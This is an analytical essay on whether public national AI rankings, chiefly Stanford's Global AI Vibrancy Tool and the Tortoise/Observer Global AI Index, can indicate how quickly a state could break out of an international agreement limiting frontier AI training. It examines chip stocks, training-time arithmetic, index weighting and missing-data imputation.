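# Public national AI power rankings as guides to breakout capacity

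## Breakout capacity and what a national AI ranking is

A national AI ranking ranks countries by a single score that combines statistics on artificial intelligence, such as research papers, private investment or the number of supercomputers. Stanford University publishes one of the best known, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Another, the Global AI Index, began at the British news company Tortoise Media in 2019 and now appears in the Observer. The consultancy Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) rank countries by how ready they are to use AI.

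Breakout capacity is how fast a state could train a forbidden model if it withdrew from or cheated on an international agreement to limit AI. This matters a good deal to the people who design such agreements. The publishers of national AI rankings do not claim to measure it, but readers can easily take a high rank for a measure of national AI power and infer breakout capacity from it.

Breakout time is the time a state would need to train a prohibited frontier model after deciding to leave or break an agreement. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable of its day. Breakout capacity is the chips, power, people and organisation that determine how long that would take.

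### From nuclear arms control to AI agreements

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control, where it means a rapid attempt to build a nuclear weapon by a state that has so far kept within agreed limits. Analysts usually measure breakout time as the time the state would need to make enough fissile material for one weapon. This matters because it determines how long other states have to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a US government assessment of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty that treated collecting information, judging whether cheating was strategically significant, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. An inspector who discovers a violation after the violator has finished has done only the first.

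Writers on AI agreements have adopted this concern. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can tell that others are complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the potential cheaters are well-resourced states. It uses limits on computation as a proxy for limits on danger because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to provide a better standard. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists breakout times among its open research questions and asks whether states could lengthen them by dismantling data centres, chips or chip production. Dismantling hardware might not be enough, because a state that kept AI systems able to automate AI research could have a very short breakout time even with little computing power, and checking that it had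 deleted those systems looks difficult.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender its larger chip clusters under supervision, so that it leaves with much less breakout capacity than it had as a member. The paper also suggests siting key AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice, based on how quickly a state outside the agreement could build a data centre after obtaining enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took about four. Finke therefore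 considers four months' notice enough for the members to stay ahead.

Gan models two countries that agree to pause, one of them six months behind the other, where the follower secretly resumes work. The leader can respond in time only if detecting the advance and restarting its own programme together take less time than the follower needs to catch up. In Gan's worked example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, because computing power keeps growing while the leader's models do not improve. An inspectorate that needs ten months to notice the cheating would therefore be quick enough at the start but too slow within a year. The inputs are hypothetical, not estimates for real countries, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact figures. Hardware also has a large effect. If the follower had as much computing power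 as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

### What a frontier training run needs

The first requirement for breakout capacity is chips that can work together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines an AI compute cluster as an interconnected collection of servers, and a data centre as the facility that houses such clusters. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so they need to be in one place or in several places with very good links. If 100,000 chips are scattered among banks, universities and cloud customers, they are not a training cluster until somebody brings them together.

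Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total speed. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, estimates the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth since 2022 at about 3.3 times a year. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.6% of that stock. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so a state that lost access to its output would have to break out largely with the chips it already held.

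A government also doesn't automatically control the chips on its soil. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. The rest was used for other work. A government that needed it quickly might requisition it, but would then have to move the chips or connect them.

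The chips need electricity. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York state. Divided by the stock of chips, that is about 1.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment, so a cluster of 100,000 would need around 170 megawatts. This estimate is rough because newer chips do more work per watt.

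Training also requires data, and leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Costs are harder to determine because companies seldom publish them for a single training run, but Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and projected that it would spend about $9 billion in 2025.

The last requirement is engineers who can keep such a run going, in an organisation that can direct them. No one can count such teams the way they count chips, but the record of who produces models gives some idea of how scarce they are. Of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI catalogued for 2025, 87 came from industry and one from academia, and three companies (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) produced 42 of them. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so probably even fewer organisations have experience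 with the largest runs.

### How long a run takes

The size of a run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A recent estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is nearly 10^27 FLOP. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) takes this estimate from a New York Times graphic based on Epoch AI's figures, and adds that it is more than 50 million times the compute used for GPT-1 in 2018. It is also about double Epoch AI's figure of 5×10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run before it. Other developers may have done larger runs without publishing the details.

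Given the size, the time follows from a division:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that training achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, and 40% is a reasonable figure for illustration. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, so a cluster of 100,000 does 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4×10^19, useful operations a second. A training run the size of Grok 4's, 5×10^26 FLOP, takes that cluster 1.25×10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about four years.

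The formula gives a plausible training time for GPT-6 Astra. The run used more than 100,000 chips at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that the chips were Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwells. If each is worth about 2.5 H100s, the cluster equalled 250,000 H100s, and a 10^27 FLOP run would take about 116 days at 40% utilisation. Stanford HAI reports that leading models have trained for more than 100 days.

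The table applies the same speed and utilisation to three sizes of run.

| Training compute | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

The runs with long times in the table are impractical. Nobody would wait 40 years for a run to finish, and even four years is hard to justify when better chips and methods may let a later starter finish sooner. Epoch AI used trends in algorithms, hardware prices and budgets to estimate the longest training time that makes sense, and notes that developers who can't lengthen their runs can add chips or spread the work over more clusters. A state under an embargo may be unable to add chips, and spreading the work helps only if it has other clusters.

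The top row matters because an agreement could set its limit far below the frontier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) explains the draft treaty with the 12-month notice period, which would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP, about a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Any state with a few thousand linked chips could exceed that limit within days or weeks. The draft therefore covers clusters of 16 or more H100-equivalents. By the same formula, a cluster of 16 would take about five years to reach the limit. Lee (2025) makes a similar point with a real model in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. By late 2025, one data centre could complete more than 20 training runs a month of the size that produced GPT-4, the frontier model of early 2023. An estimate of a state's breakout time is therefore of little use unless it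 specifies the prohibited model.

Breakout time also depends on the date. While development continues, the compute needed to reach the target rises. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If an agreement froze the target but not the number of chips, breakout time would fall. A cluster that grew by 3.3 times in a year, in step with the world's stock, would cut the 145-day run to about 44 days.

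All these figures cover only the final training run. A state without a suitable cluster must first acquire chips and build one. With Finke's construction times of four to 12 months, a Grok 4-sized run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would finish nine to 17 months after construction began, even if the chips were ready when the building was. Preparing data and software takes more time, and some runs fail and have to start again. Developers also run many smaller experiments to find out what to train. Epoch AI excludes these from "training compute". It thinks OpenAI probably used more total computation on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final run was smaller.

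Copying published or stolen methods shortens the wait, because a state need not repeat the experiments that produced them. In Gan's example, the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, though this share follows from the model's assumptions and nobody has measured it directly. It is still a reason to use the division to rule out quick breakouts by states with few chips, and to be much more careful about using it to predict breakout dates for other states.

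### Indexes, indicators, pillars and weights

The rankings combine a wider set of measurements into a single score, called a composite index. Each measurement, such as the number of AI patents granted in a year, is an indicator. Patents and dollars have no common unit, so the publisher rescales the indicators, often to run from 0 to 100, and then averages them. Publishers usually group related indicators into pillars, such as infrastructure or education, and combine the pillar scores into the total.

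An indicator's weight is its share of its pillar, and a pillar's weight is its share of the total. Multiplying the two gives the indicator's effective weight. If infrastructure counts for 20% of an index and contains ten equally weighted indicators, one of them computing power, then computing power has an effective weight of 2%. A country that raised its computing score from 40 to 80 would gain 0.8 of a point overall. If internet speed were another of the ten, an equal rise in that score would add the same amount. Whoever builds the index chooses the weights based on what it is for.

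*The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, Puerta Pereira's survey for the Portulans Institute, compares nine of these efforts. They use 12 to 122 indicators and cover 19 to 193 countries. Some deal mainly with AI development and adoption, others with whether governments regulate AI responsibly, and a few with both. Two produce no overall country score. One of these is Stanford's AI Index Report, an annual collection of statistics and the source of the chip and power figures above. It is easy to confuse with the Global AI Index, which ranks countries and has a different publisher.

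### What people use the rankings for

Publishers mention policymakers more than any other audience. Puerta Pereira writes that the indexes inform policy, show governments where their national AI ecosystems are strong or weak, and promote transparency and accountability. The indexes address different questions. Oxford Insights assesses how ready governments are to use AI in public services, while the Latin American AI Index profiles countries to help guide strategy in the region. A minister who wants to know whether the country trains too few specialists can learn something from such indexes, particularly from their separate pillars.

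Stanford's purpose is broader. When the university relaunched its tool in 2024, project manager Nestor Maslej said it should help policymakers, business leaders and the public "ground these geopolitical AI narratives in fact" (Stanford HAI, *Global AI Power Rankings*, 2024). Vanessa Parli, Stanford HAI's director of research, explained that users can change the weights because people disagree about what defines a country's standing in AI. That is a modest claim about what the score means. But the word "power" in the announcement's headline suggests more, and a reader could easily go on to infer how quickly a country could achieve a breakout.

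Whether the step is sound depends on whether the rankings put states in the right order of breakout time and whether a time can be read off the score. A ranking might well pass the first test and fail the second. It passes the first if countries higher in the table could generally train a frontier model sooner. The second requires a stable relation between points and months, and the training formula gives some reason to doubt that one exists. A state with a tenth of the chips needs ten times as long for the same run, but in the imaginary index above, a tenfold fall in the computing score would lower its total by at most 1.8 points out of 100. Treaty designers would need an estimate in months, because in Gan's model halving the time available for a response doubles the monitoring needed to deter a breakout.

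## Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

The Global AI Vibrancy Tool is a website that scores and ranks 36 countries for each year since 2017. The team that runs it also writes the AI Index Report. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024), the method paper for the November 2024 edition, defines AI vibrancy as "the level of activity, development, and impact of AI technologies within a country".

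The Global AI Vibrancy Tool measures something much broader than the ability to train a frontier model. A country counts as more vibrant if its universities offer more AI courses in English or its parliament talks about AI more often. The tool also largely measures one year's activity, such as the papers researchers published or the money start-ups raised. Breakout capacity depends more on what a state has accumulated, since a chip bought three years ago may be slower than a new one but can still train a model.

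The 2024 edition has 42 indicators in eight pillars. The team looked for indicators that were relevant to AI, came from reliable sources and covered many countries every year. They wanted to include the share of businesses that use AI, but the available surveys covered too few countries. The need for broad country coverage also makes it hard to include the figures that matter most for breakout, because few companies or governments publish how many AI chips they hold.

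The tool has two strengths. Nearly all its indicators concern AI specifically, whereas some other indexes rely on general statistics such as total public spending on research. The team also publishes its data, formulas and weights, so anyone can work out how much each indicator contributes to a country's score.

### From raw figures to a score

The calculation has three steps. The first is min-max normalisation, which puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

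indicator score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The country with the most AI patents gets 100 for patents, and the country with the fewest gets 0. The next step is to average the indicators within each pillar, using weights between 0 and 10:

pillar score = sum of (indicator weight × indicator score) ÷ sum of the indicator weights

The last step averages the pillars in the same way:

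total score = sum of (pillar weight × pillar score) ÷ sum of the pillar weights

Private investment illustrates how the effective weights work. In 2023, American AI start-ups raised $67.22 billion from private investors and Chinese start-ups raised $7.76 billion, the second-highest figure. If the lowest country raised almost nothing, the United States scores 100 on this indicator and China about 11.5. The indicator has 10 of the 63 units of weight in the economy pillar, and that pillar has 8 of the 35 units in the index, so the indicator's effective weight is 10/63 × 8/35, or 3.6%. It adds 3.6 points to the United States' total score and 0.4 to China's.

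In the same calculation, a strong result on one indicator can compensate for a weak result on another. The United States produced 61 notable models in 2023 and China 15, which puts China about 2.8 points behind. But China granted nearly three times as many AI patents, which offsets roughly 2 of those points. That may be reasonable for measuring vibrancy, but patents can't make up for a shortage of models and the experience of building them when a state wants to train a frontier model.

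Min-max normalisation also pushes most countries' scores close together on indicators where one or two countries are far ahead. On private investment, for example, the United States leads by so much that every country below China scores less than 12 out of 100. A country that attracts $3 billion gains only about 0.1 of a point in the total over a country that attracts $1 billion. The order of the middle countries therefore depends heavily on indicators with a more even spread, such as internet speed.

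The scale is relative to each year's best and worst performers, so a country's score can fall while its capacity grows. Suppose the index included a count of AI chips, and the lowest country had none. A country with 20,000 chips would score 20 if the leader had 100,000. If it doubled its stock to 40,000 while the leader's grew to 400,000, its score would halve to 10, even though it could finish a given training run in half the time. This matters under an agreement that limits training compute, because the time a state needs to exceed the limit depends on its own chips, not on the size of the leader's stock.

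### What the default weights reward

Four senior members of the AI Index team each assigned weights to the pillars and indicators, and the team used the median of their answers. Fattorini and colleagues mention other methods, but point out that equal weights can oversimplify and that weights derived statistically from how the indicators vary together can be hard to interpret.

The weights reflect the quality of the data as well as the importance of the subject. The four thought education and responsible AI were relatively important, but gave both pillars a low weight because the data covered some countries much better than others. Three indicators cover so few countries that the team set their weights to zero, so only 39 of the 42 affect the score. The team calls infrastructure critical, but gave it 6 out of 10 because it lacked figures on things such as data centres, so that weight shouldn't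 be read as an estimate of how much infrastructure matters.

Research and development makes up 28.57% of the total score, the economy 22.86%, infrastructure 17.14%, and policy and governance 11.43%. Education, responsible AI and public opinion make up 5.71% each, and diversity 2.86%. The five categories listed after infrastructure together account for 31.4%, nearly twice infrastructure's share. The table gives the effective weights of some indicators, calculated from the published weights.

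| Indicator or group | Share of its pillar | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers and citations (four indicators) | 41.4% | 11.8% |
| Number and total speed of supercomputers (two indicators) | 51.4% | 8.8% |
| AI projects on GitHub and the stars users give them (two indicators) | 21.4% | 6.1% |
| Semiconductor exports | 27.0% | 4.6% |
| Existence of a national AI strategy | 38.5% | 4.4% |
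| AI laws passed | 38.5% | 4.4% |
| Notable models | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| Internet speed | 21.6% | 3.7% |
| Total private investment | 15.9% | 3.6% |
| AI patents granted | 11.4% | 3.3% |
| Gender balance of AI talent | 100% | 2.9% |

The two supercomputer indicators are the only direct measures of computing power. Both come from the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers that omits many large AI clusters because owners choose whether to submit their machines. The indicators' combined weight was probably higher in the 2023 ranking because the team had no semiconductor export figures for that year. When an indicator is missing for every country, the team drops it and shares its weight among the others. If that weight stayed within the infrastructure pillar, as the formula for pillar scores implies, the supercomputer indicators' combined weight rose to 12.1% of the total and internet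 speed's to 5.1%.

Even a 12.1% weight is small for compute, which determines how long a training run takes. A country that lost all its supercomputers would lose at most 12.1 points out of 100, and most countries would lose far less because they have few points from supercomputers. No indicator measures electricity supply or counts the AI chips in commercial data centres.

The paper describes its semiconductor exports indicator as exports of diodes, transistors and similar devices, including photosensitive ones. In the international customs system, that description belongs to a category that also covers solar cells, while processors fall under a separate heading for integrated circuits. A large exporter of solar cells could therefore do well on this indicator without being able to make AI chips, an ability that would be relevant to a state that had lost access to foreign chips.

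The investment figures have a related gap. They count money that AI start-ups receive, so they miss a data centre that a technology company pays for out of its profits. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) cautions that private investment figures probably understate China's total spending on AI because they leave out the government's guidance funds, which invest state money in favoured industries. A government attempting a breakout would very likely use public money too.

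Some of the remaining indicators have little to do with building models. A country scores 100 on one indicator if it has published a national AI strategy and 0 if it hasn't, which makes a difference of 4.4 points in its total. Having more notable models than any other country is worth 3.7 points. The index also counts every AI law as a sign of activity, whatever the law does. If a country joined an agreement and passed a law banning frontier training, the law would raise its score. This is reasonable for a measure of how actively governments are dealing with AI, but a higher score can therefore accompany lower breakout capacity.

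The talent indicators come from LinkedIn. One measures the share of a country's LinkedIn members who list AI skills or work in AI jobs. A country with 500 AI engineers can therefore score higher on it than one with 50,000 if it has few enough members. LinkedIn profiles also can't show how many of those people have kept a training run going on tens of thousands of chips, the experience a breakout would require.

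### How countries reach the middle of the table

The United States and China ranked first and second for 2023, far ahead of the rest. The next eight countries were within about nine points of one another, from the United Kingdom in third with 27.21 to Singapore in tenth with 18.15, so relatively minor indicators could determine their order.

The United Kingdom's third place owed a great deal to courses and parliamentary debates. It offered the most AI study programmes in English, and its parliament mentioned AI more often than any other country's legislature, so it scored 100 on both indicators. Each has an effective weight of 2.6%, and together they gave the United Kingdom 5.3 points, more than the 4.7 points separating it from France in sixth place. The United Kingdom also has DeepMind, the Google subsidiary behind much leading AI research, which is a much better reason to think the country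 could train a powerful model.

Fattorini and colleagues also publish three narrower rankings, called sub-indices. One of these, the Innovation Index, keeps the main research and infrastructure indicators and leaves out investment, laws and public opinion. Under the same default weights, the supercomputer indicators would make up about 26% of its score for 2023. The United States and China again came first and second, with India third and Japan fourth, so the United Kingdom was fifth at best. Of Stanford's published scores, this one probably comes closest to measuring breakout capacity, although papers, patents and GitHub projects still account for much of its weight.

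Percentages and growth rates can lift a small country close to a much larger one on the Economic Competitiveness Index. Luxembourg scored 26.25 for 2023, just behind China's 27.09. It was among the top three countries for growth in AI hiring, concentration of AI talent and net inflow of people with AI skills. These indicators are adjusted for size even in the version of the ranking that uses absolute values. The score might help an investor looking for a lively market for AI workers, but it is a poor guide to capacity for a large training run, for which Luxembourg has far less money and far fewer engineers than China.

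The United States led the Policy, Governance and Public Engagement Index with 63.14, ahead of the United Kingdom with 60.21 and Belgium with 55.92. The index covers public discussion and legislation, which have almost no bearing on how fast a country could train AI models, but its indicators also count in the main ranking.

### Missing data

When a country has no figure for an indicator, the team fills the gap with the median of the other countries' values for that year. This keeps countries with missing data from dropping out of the ranking. It works best when the country is typical and the figure is missing by chance.

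If a country has no machine on the TOP500, its number of listed supercomputers is zero, but the paper's coverage figures suggest that the team treated that number as missing. The two supercomputer indicators cover 27 of the 36 countries (75%) in 2023. Coverage was 72% in 2017, fell to 69% the next year and later rose again, as one would expect if countries disappeared from the data whenever their last machine dropped off the list. The indicator for notable models, by contrast, has 100% coverage in every year, although some of the 36 countries almost certainly produced none, so the team must have entered zeros for them.

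If so, nine countries without a listed supercomputer received the 2023 median, the value of the 14th of the 27 countries that had one. They would score at least as well as about half the countries with listed machines. The effect on the total is small, because the leaders have so many machines that the median is close to zero after normalisation. If the leading country had 150 machines, the median country had five and the lowest country had one, the imputed value would add about 0.15 of a point. But someone using the supercomputer figures to identify states with no large machines would get the wrong answer for those states.

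The same thing probably happened with foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many uses. Only 15 countries have data on them for 2023, and the other 21 seem to have received the median of those 15. The team gave the three foundation-model indicators a weight of 3 each because it knew that its sources favoured English-language models.

Imputation can matter much more when countries' values are evenly spread. LinkedIn supplies five indicators, each covering 24 or 25 of the countries, with a combined effective weight of 10.5%. If the median on these indicators were 40 out of 100, a country without LinkedIn data would get about 4.2 points from them, almost as much as the gap between third and sixth place.

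The amount of imputation varies widely between countries. In 2023, the United States had data for 98% of the indicators, missing only semiconductor exports, for which no country had data. China had 83% and Saudi Arabia 57%. Russia had 55%, or 23 of the 42 indicators, down from 79% a year earlier. Excluding semiconductor exports and the three indicators with a weight of zero, at least 15 of the 38 values behind Russia's score were medians of other countries.

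Fattorini and colleagues normally require average coverage of 70% over three years. They made exceptions for Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Mexico, Malaysia and Estonia because of their strategic importance, but advise caution in reading these countries' results. Caution is especially important when assessing breakout, because a government preparing one has good reasons to hide what it is doing. The less it publishes, the closer the imputed part of its score comes to that of an average country.

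Other countries do not appear at all, including Iran, North Korea and, most importantly, Taiwan, the home of TSMC. The ranking therefore can't help a treaty inspector decide whether a frontier training run is likely in any of the three, though the inspector might already consider it unlikely. When the tool came out in 2024, Maslej told Stanford HAI that the team was continually adding countries, but it still covered only 36 in April 2026.

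The gap in data on data centres may be easier to fill. Stanford HAI now reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Such a count would be an improvement, but it would give a small building full of web servers the same weight as a campus with 100,000 AI chips. A measure of breakout capacity would need the number and type of chips in each data centre and a rough measure of how well they are linked.

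### The 2025 edition and the second ranking of 2023

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), released in November 2025, extended the data to 2024. It scores 23 indicators, down from 42, according to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*. The team also reduced the eight pillars to seven by moving the indicators on education, the workforce and diversity into a new talent pillar. Because far fewer indicators now share the total, the effective weights must also differ, so the percentages in the table of weights above apply only to the 2024 edition.

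News coverage has sometimes mixed the two up. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* and AIgazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete* both give the new results but describe a tool with 42 indicators and eight categories. AI Spectrum India presents the scores as results for 2025, although the data end in 2024. A reader who looks up the published weights to explain a new score could easily use the wrong ones.

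The team also recalculated earlier years with the new method, so two rankings of the same year can be compared. The 2024 edition ranked the United Kingdom third and India fourth for 2023. The 2025 edition ranked them sixth and seventh for that year, as India Weekly's *India rises to 3rd in Stanford's 2025 Global AI Vibrancy Ranking* reports.

| Country | Rank for 2023, 2024 edition | Rank for 2023, 2025 edition | Rank for 2024, 2025 edition |
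|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3rd | 6th | 5th |
| India | 4th | 7th | 3rd |

The United Kingdom and India each moved down three places in the ranking for 2023, though nothing had happened in either country. Revised data may explain part of the change, and the new indicators and weights the rest. The change makes it hard to tell how a country is doing. In the 2025 edition, the United Kingdom rose from sixth to fifth between 2023 and 2024, but comparing the two editions' headline results suggests that it fell from third to fifth. India rose four places within the 2025 edition, but only one between the two headline results.

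Comparing within a single edition is better because it holds the method constant, but it doesn't show which method ranks countries better for 2023. The problem is worse for breakout, since the time Britain would have needed to train a particular model in 2023 can't have changed because Stanford chose different indicators two years later. If Britain's 2023 rank differs by three places between editions, at least one of those ranks was a poor guide to its breakout time.

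The top two places stayed the same across the two editions, with the United States first and China second for 2023 in the 2024 edition and for 2024 in the 2025 edition. Their lead over the other countries was large enough that the change of method did not alter their ranks. Further down, the scores are very close. South Korea was fourth for 2024 with 17.24 points and the United Kingdom fifth with 16.64, and AI Spectrum India reports similarly small differences across much of the top 20.

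Stanford HAI announced in April 2026 that it would update the tool by the end of the year, but in mid-November the 2025 edition was still current. The update may change the order again.

### The authors' caveats and the adjustable weights

Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings depend heavily on the weights, and that slight changes to them can significantly affect the positions of middle- and lower-ranked countries. They advise readers to interpret ranks outside the top few places more flexibly. They also warn that an unusually high or low figure can shift a country's rank in a single year. For example, large share offerings and sales of minority stakes helped the United Arab Emirates reach fifth place for 2023, and such deals may not recur. The team plans to offer three- or five-year averages to smooth out these jumps.

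Comparisons over longer periods also need care because a country's ranks for 2017 and 2023 rest on different sets of statistics, although they appear on the same chart. Data on internet speed and social media begin in 2020, and data on foundation models begin in 2019. Even the United States had figures for just 62% of the indicators in 2017.

The team mainly addresses disagreements about weights with sliders on the website, which let users weight every pillar and indicator from 0 to 10. Stanford HAI's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* describes the default weights as the team's own assessment and invites users to substitute theirs. This is a good approach because no single set of weights could suit both an education minister and an investor, and a published method with sliders shows users a choice that a fixed ranking would hide. Users can also quickly test how solid a result is. If a small change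 in the weights drops a country from fourth to ninth, users know not to rely much on its fourth place.

The weight sliders are less helpful to someone interested in breakout, because they only change how much the existing indicators count. A user can give supercomputers a weight of 10 and social media a weight of 0, which would remove some of the least relevant material, but can't add the number of AI chips in a country or replace an imputed median with a real figure. The tool also still averages the indicators, so a country with hardly any computing power can partly make up for it with research papers. The team has suggested adding a way to test different imputation methods, which would at least show users which countries' scores depend most on guesses.

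### Ranking countries per person

Another control on the website switches from absolute values to values per person, which changes the ranking considerably. Luxembourg leads the per-person ranking for 2023 with 46.84 points, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. The paper also lists Finland, Ireland, Israel, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Sweden as high scorers, but not China or India, which rank second and fourth in absolute terms.

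The absolute and per-person rankings are both valid. The first shows where most AI activity takes place, and the second shows where it is large relative to the population. A Finnish minister who wants to know whether the country is making the most of its people would learn little from the fact that the United States has more AI companies, and could learn more from a per-person comparison with Sweden. Small countries with strong universities and a lot of investment also get some recognition in the per-person table that they don't get in the absolute one.

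A country's population does not affect how long a training run takes. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, a run the size of Grok 4's would take four years in either Luxembourg or India. Luxembourg would have vastly more chips per person and so would score far higher on a per-capita indicator, but it would not finish any sooner. The absolute ranking is therefore better suited than the per-capita one to questions about breakout, even though it includes courses, laws and social-media posts.

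## The Global AI Index from Tortoise and the Observer

The Global AI Index combines measures of a country's absolute size in AI with measures of its size relative to its population or economy. Stanford keeps the two in separate rankings. Tortoise Media launched the index in December 2019. In *On The Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh* (Zicari, 2020), Mousavizadeh, the Tortoise partner who directed the index, said that three governments had asked for a detailed index to help them set and track their national AI strategies. Tortoise bought the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, in 2025, and the index now appears under the newspaper's name.

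Tortoise chose the 54 countries in the first edition largely because they had made AI a national priority, for instance by publishing a strategy or appointing an AI minister. *On the new Tortoise Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh* (Zicari, 2021) attributes the addition of eight more countries a year later to their recently published national strategies. The expanded edition came with dashboards on which officials could set policy targets and see how meeting them would change their country's rank. This approach suits governments that want to compare strategies better than it suits a treaty inspector, because a state that builds up its AI programme quietly has no reason to publish a strategy and so might not have qualified for the early editions.

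### Capacity and the seven sub-pillars

Tortoise describes the index as a measure of "capacity", which Mousavizadeh defined as "the amount of something that a system can contain or produce". Mousavizadeh said that a country with more capacity is better able to create and sustain AI solutions, now and in the future. An AI solution can be a hospital's software for reading scans or a bank's fraud detector, so a country could have a lot of this capacity without having a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

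*The Global AI Index* (Cesareo and White, 2023) divides capacity into three pillars and seven sub-pillars. The table adds the weights for the 2023 edition, as reported in Upadhyay's *Global AI Index in a Glance*.

| Pillar | Sub-pillar | Weight in 2023 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Talent | 15% | People with AI skills |
| Implementation | Infrastructure | 11% | Electricity, internet and supercomputing |
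| Implementation | Operating environment | 6% | Regulation and public opinion |
| Innovation | Research | 26% | Researchers, papers and citations |
| Innovation | Development | 14% | The platforms and algorithms behind AI projects |
| Investment | Commercial | 24% | Start-ups and private investment |
| Investment | Government strategy | 4% | Public spending commitments and national strategies |

Research and commercial activity make up half of the score. Mousavizadeh said in 2020 that the experts Tortoise consulted had agreed that talent, research and investment were the leading factors. Like Stanford, Tortoise also considers data quality when setting weights, and it reduces an indicator's weight when only some countries have figures for it. This rule probably limits the weight of AI chips, because figures on them are scarce.

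Tortoise seems to have kept much the same weights for 2024. ictt.by's *Информационно-аналитическая справка по отчету «Глобальный индекс ИИ 2024»*, a Russian-language briefing on that edition, gives sub-pillar scores for nine leading countries. If the 2023 weights are applied to those scores and the results are rescaled so that the United States gets 100, six of the nine totals match the published ones to the nearest point. Singapore, South Korea and Israel come out between 0.7 and 1.6 points too low. The number of indicators has changed again since that edition, and the weights may have changed too.

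Under the same weights, other strengths can largely compensate for missing hardware. The United States scored 100 for infrastructure in 2024. If it lost every supercomputer and AI chip and that score fell to 0, its total would fall only to about 88. China, in second place, would have about 57 even if its infrastructure score rose to 100. The United States would still lead the index even though it could no longer train a model of any size.

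### What the infrastructure and talent scores count

Puerta Pereira names three measures of infrastructure in the 2024 edition: national supercomputing capacity, involvement in semiconductor manufacturing, and access to the high-end chips that developers use for large-scale AI training. All three are relevant to a training run, and they look like an improvement on the early editions. *Global indicators and AI policy* (Erkkilä, 2023) describes an infrastructure score that combined the TOP500 list of supercomputers with broadband speeds and general statistics from the World Bank and the OECD. Tortoise also counted 5G networks, which don't help with a training run.

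The measure of access to high-end chips comes closest to what a treaty inspector would want to know. But access may include chips that a country's companies rent from a foreign cloud provider, which could cut them off as soon as the country left an agreement. Involvement in semiconductor manufacturing has a similar weakness. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but it has no factory that could make leading AI chips if imports stopped. A reliable electricity supply to homes and offices also doesn't show that the grid could spare enough power for a large AI cluster.

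Singapore's result suggests that the infrastructure score follows the number of chips only loosely. Singapore scored 50 in 2024, half the American score. According to figures in *The Epoch Brief*, even if Singapore had received all the AI computing power delivered outside the United States and China since 2022, it would have only a quarter as much as the United States. The two sources' dates don't match exactly, but that can't explain so wide a gap. Singapore probably owes much of its score to indicators that adjust for a country's size.

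For talent, Erkkilä lists LinkedIn counts of AI engineers, data scientists and machine learning engineers, and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and on Kaggle, which runs data-science competitions. Tortoise also counted downloads of the programming languages R and Python, users of an online AI course from Amazon, and science and computing graduates. The number of machine learning engineers matters somewhat for a training run, although few of them will have worked on a large one. Downloads of R, a language for statistics, hardly matter, but according to Mousavizadeh they helped Israel climb from 12th to fifth in the 2020 edition.

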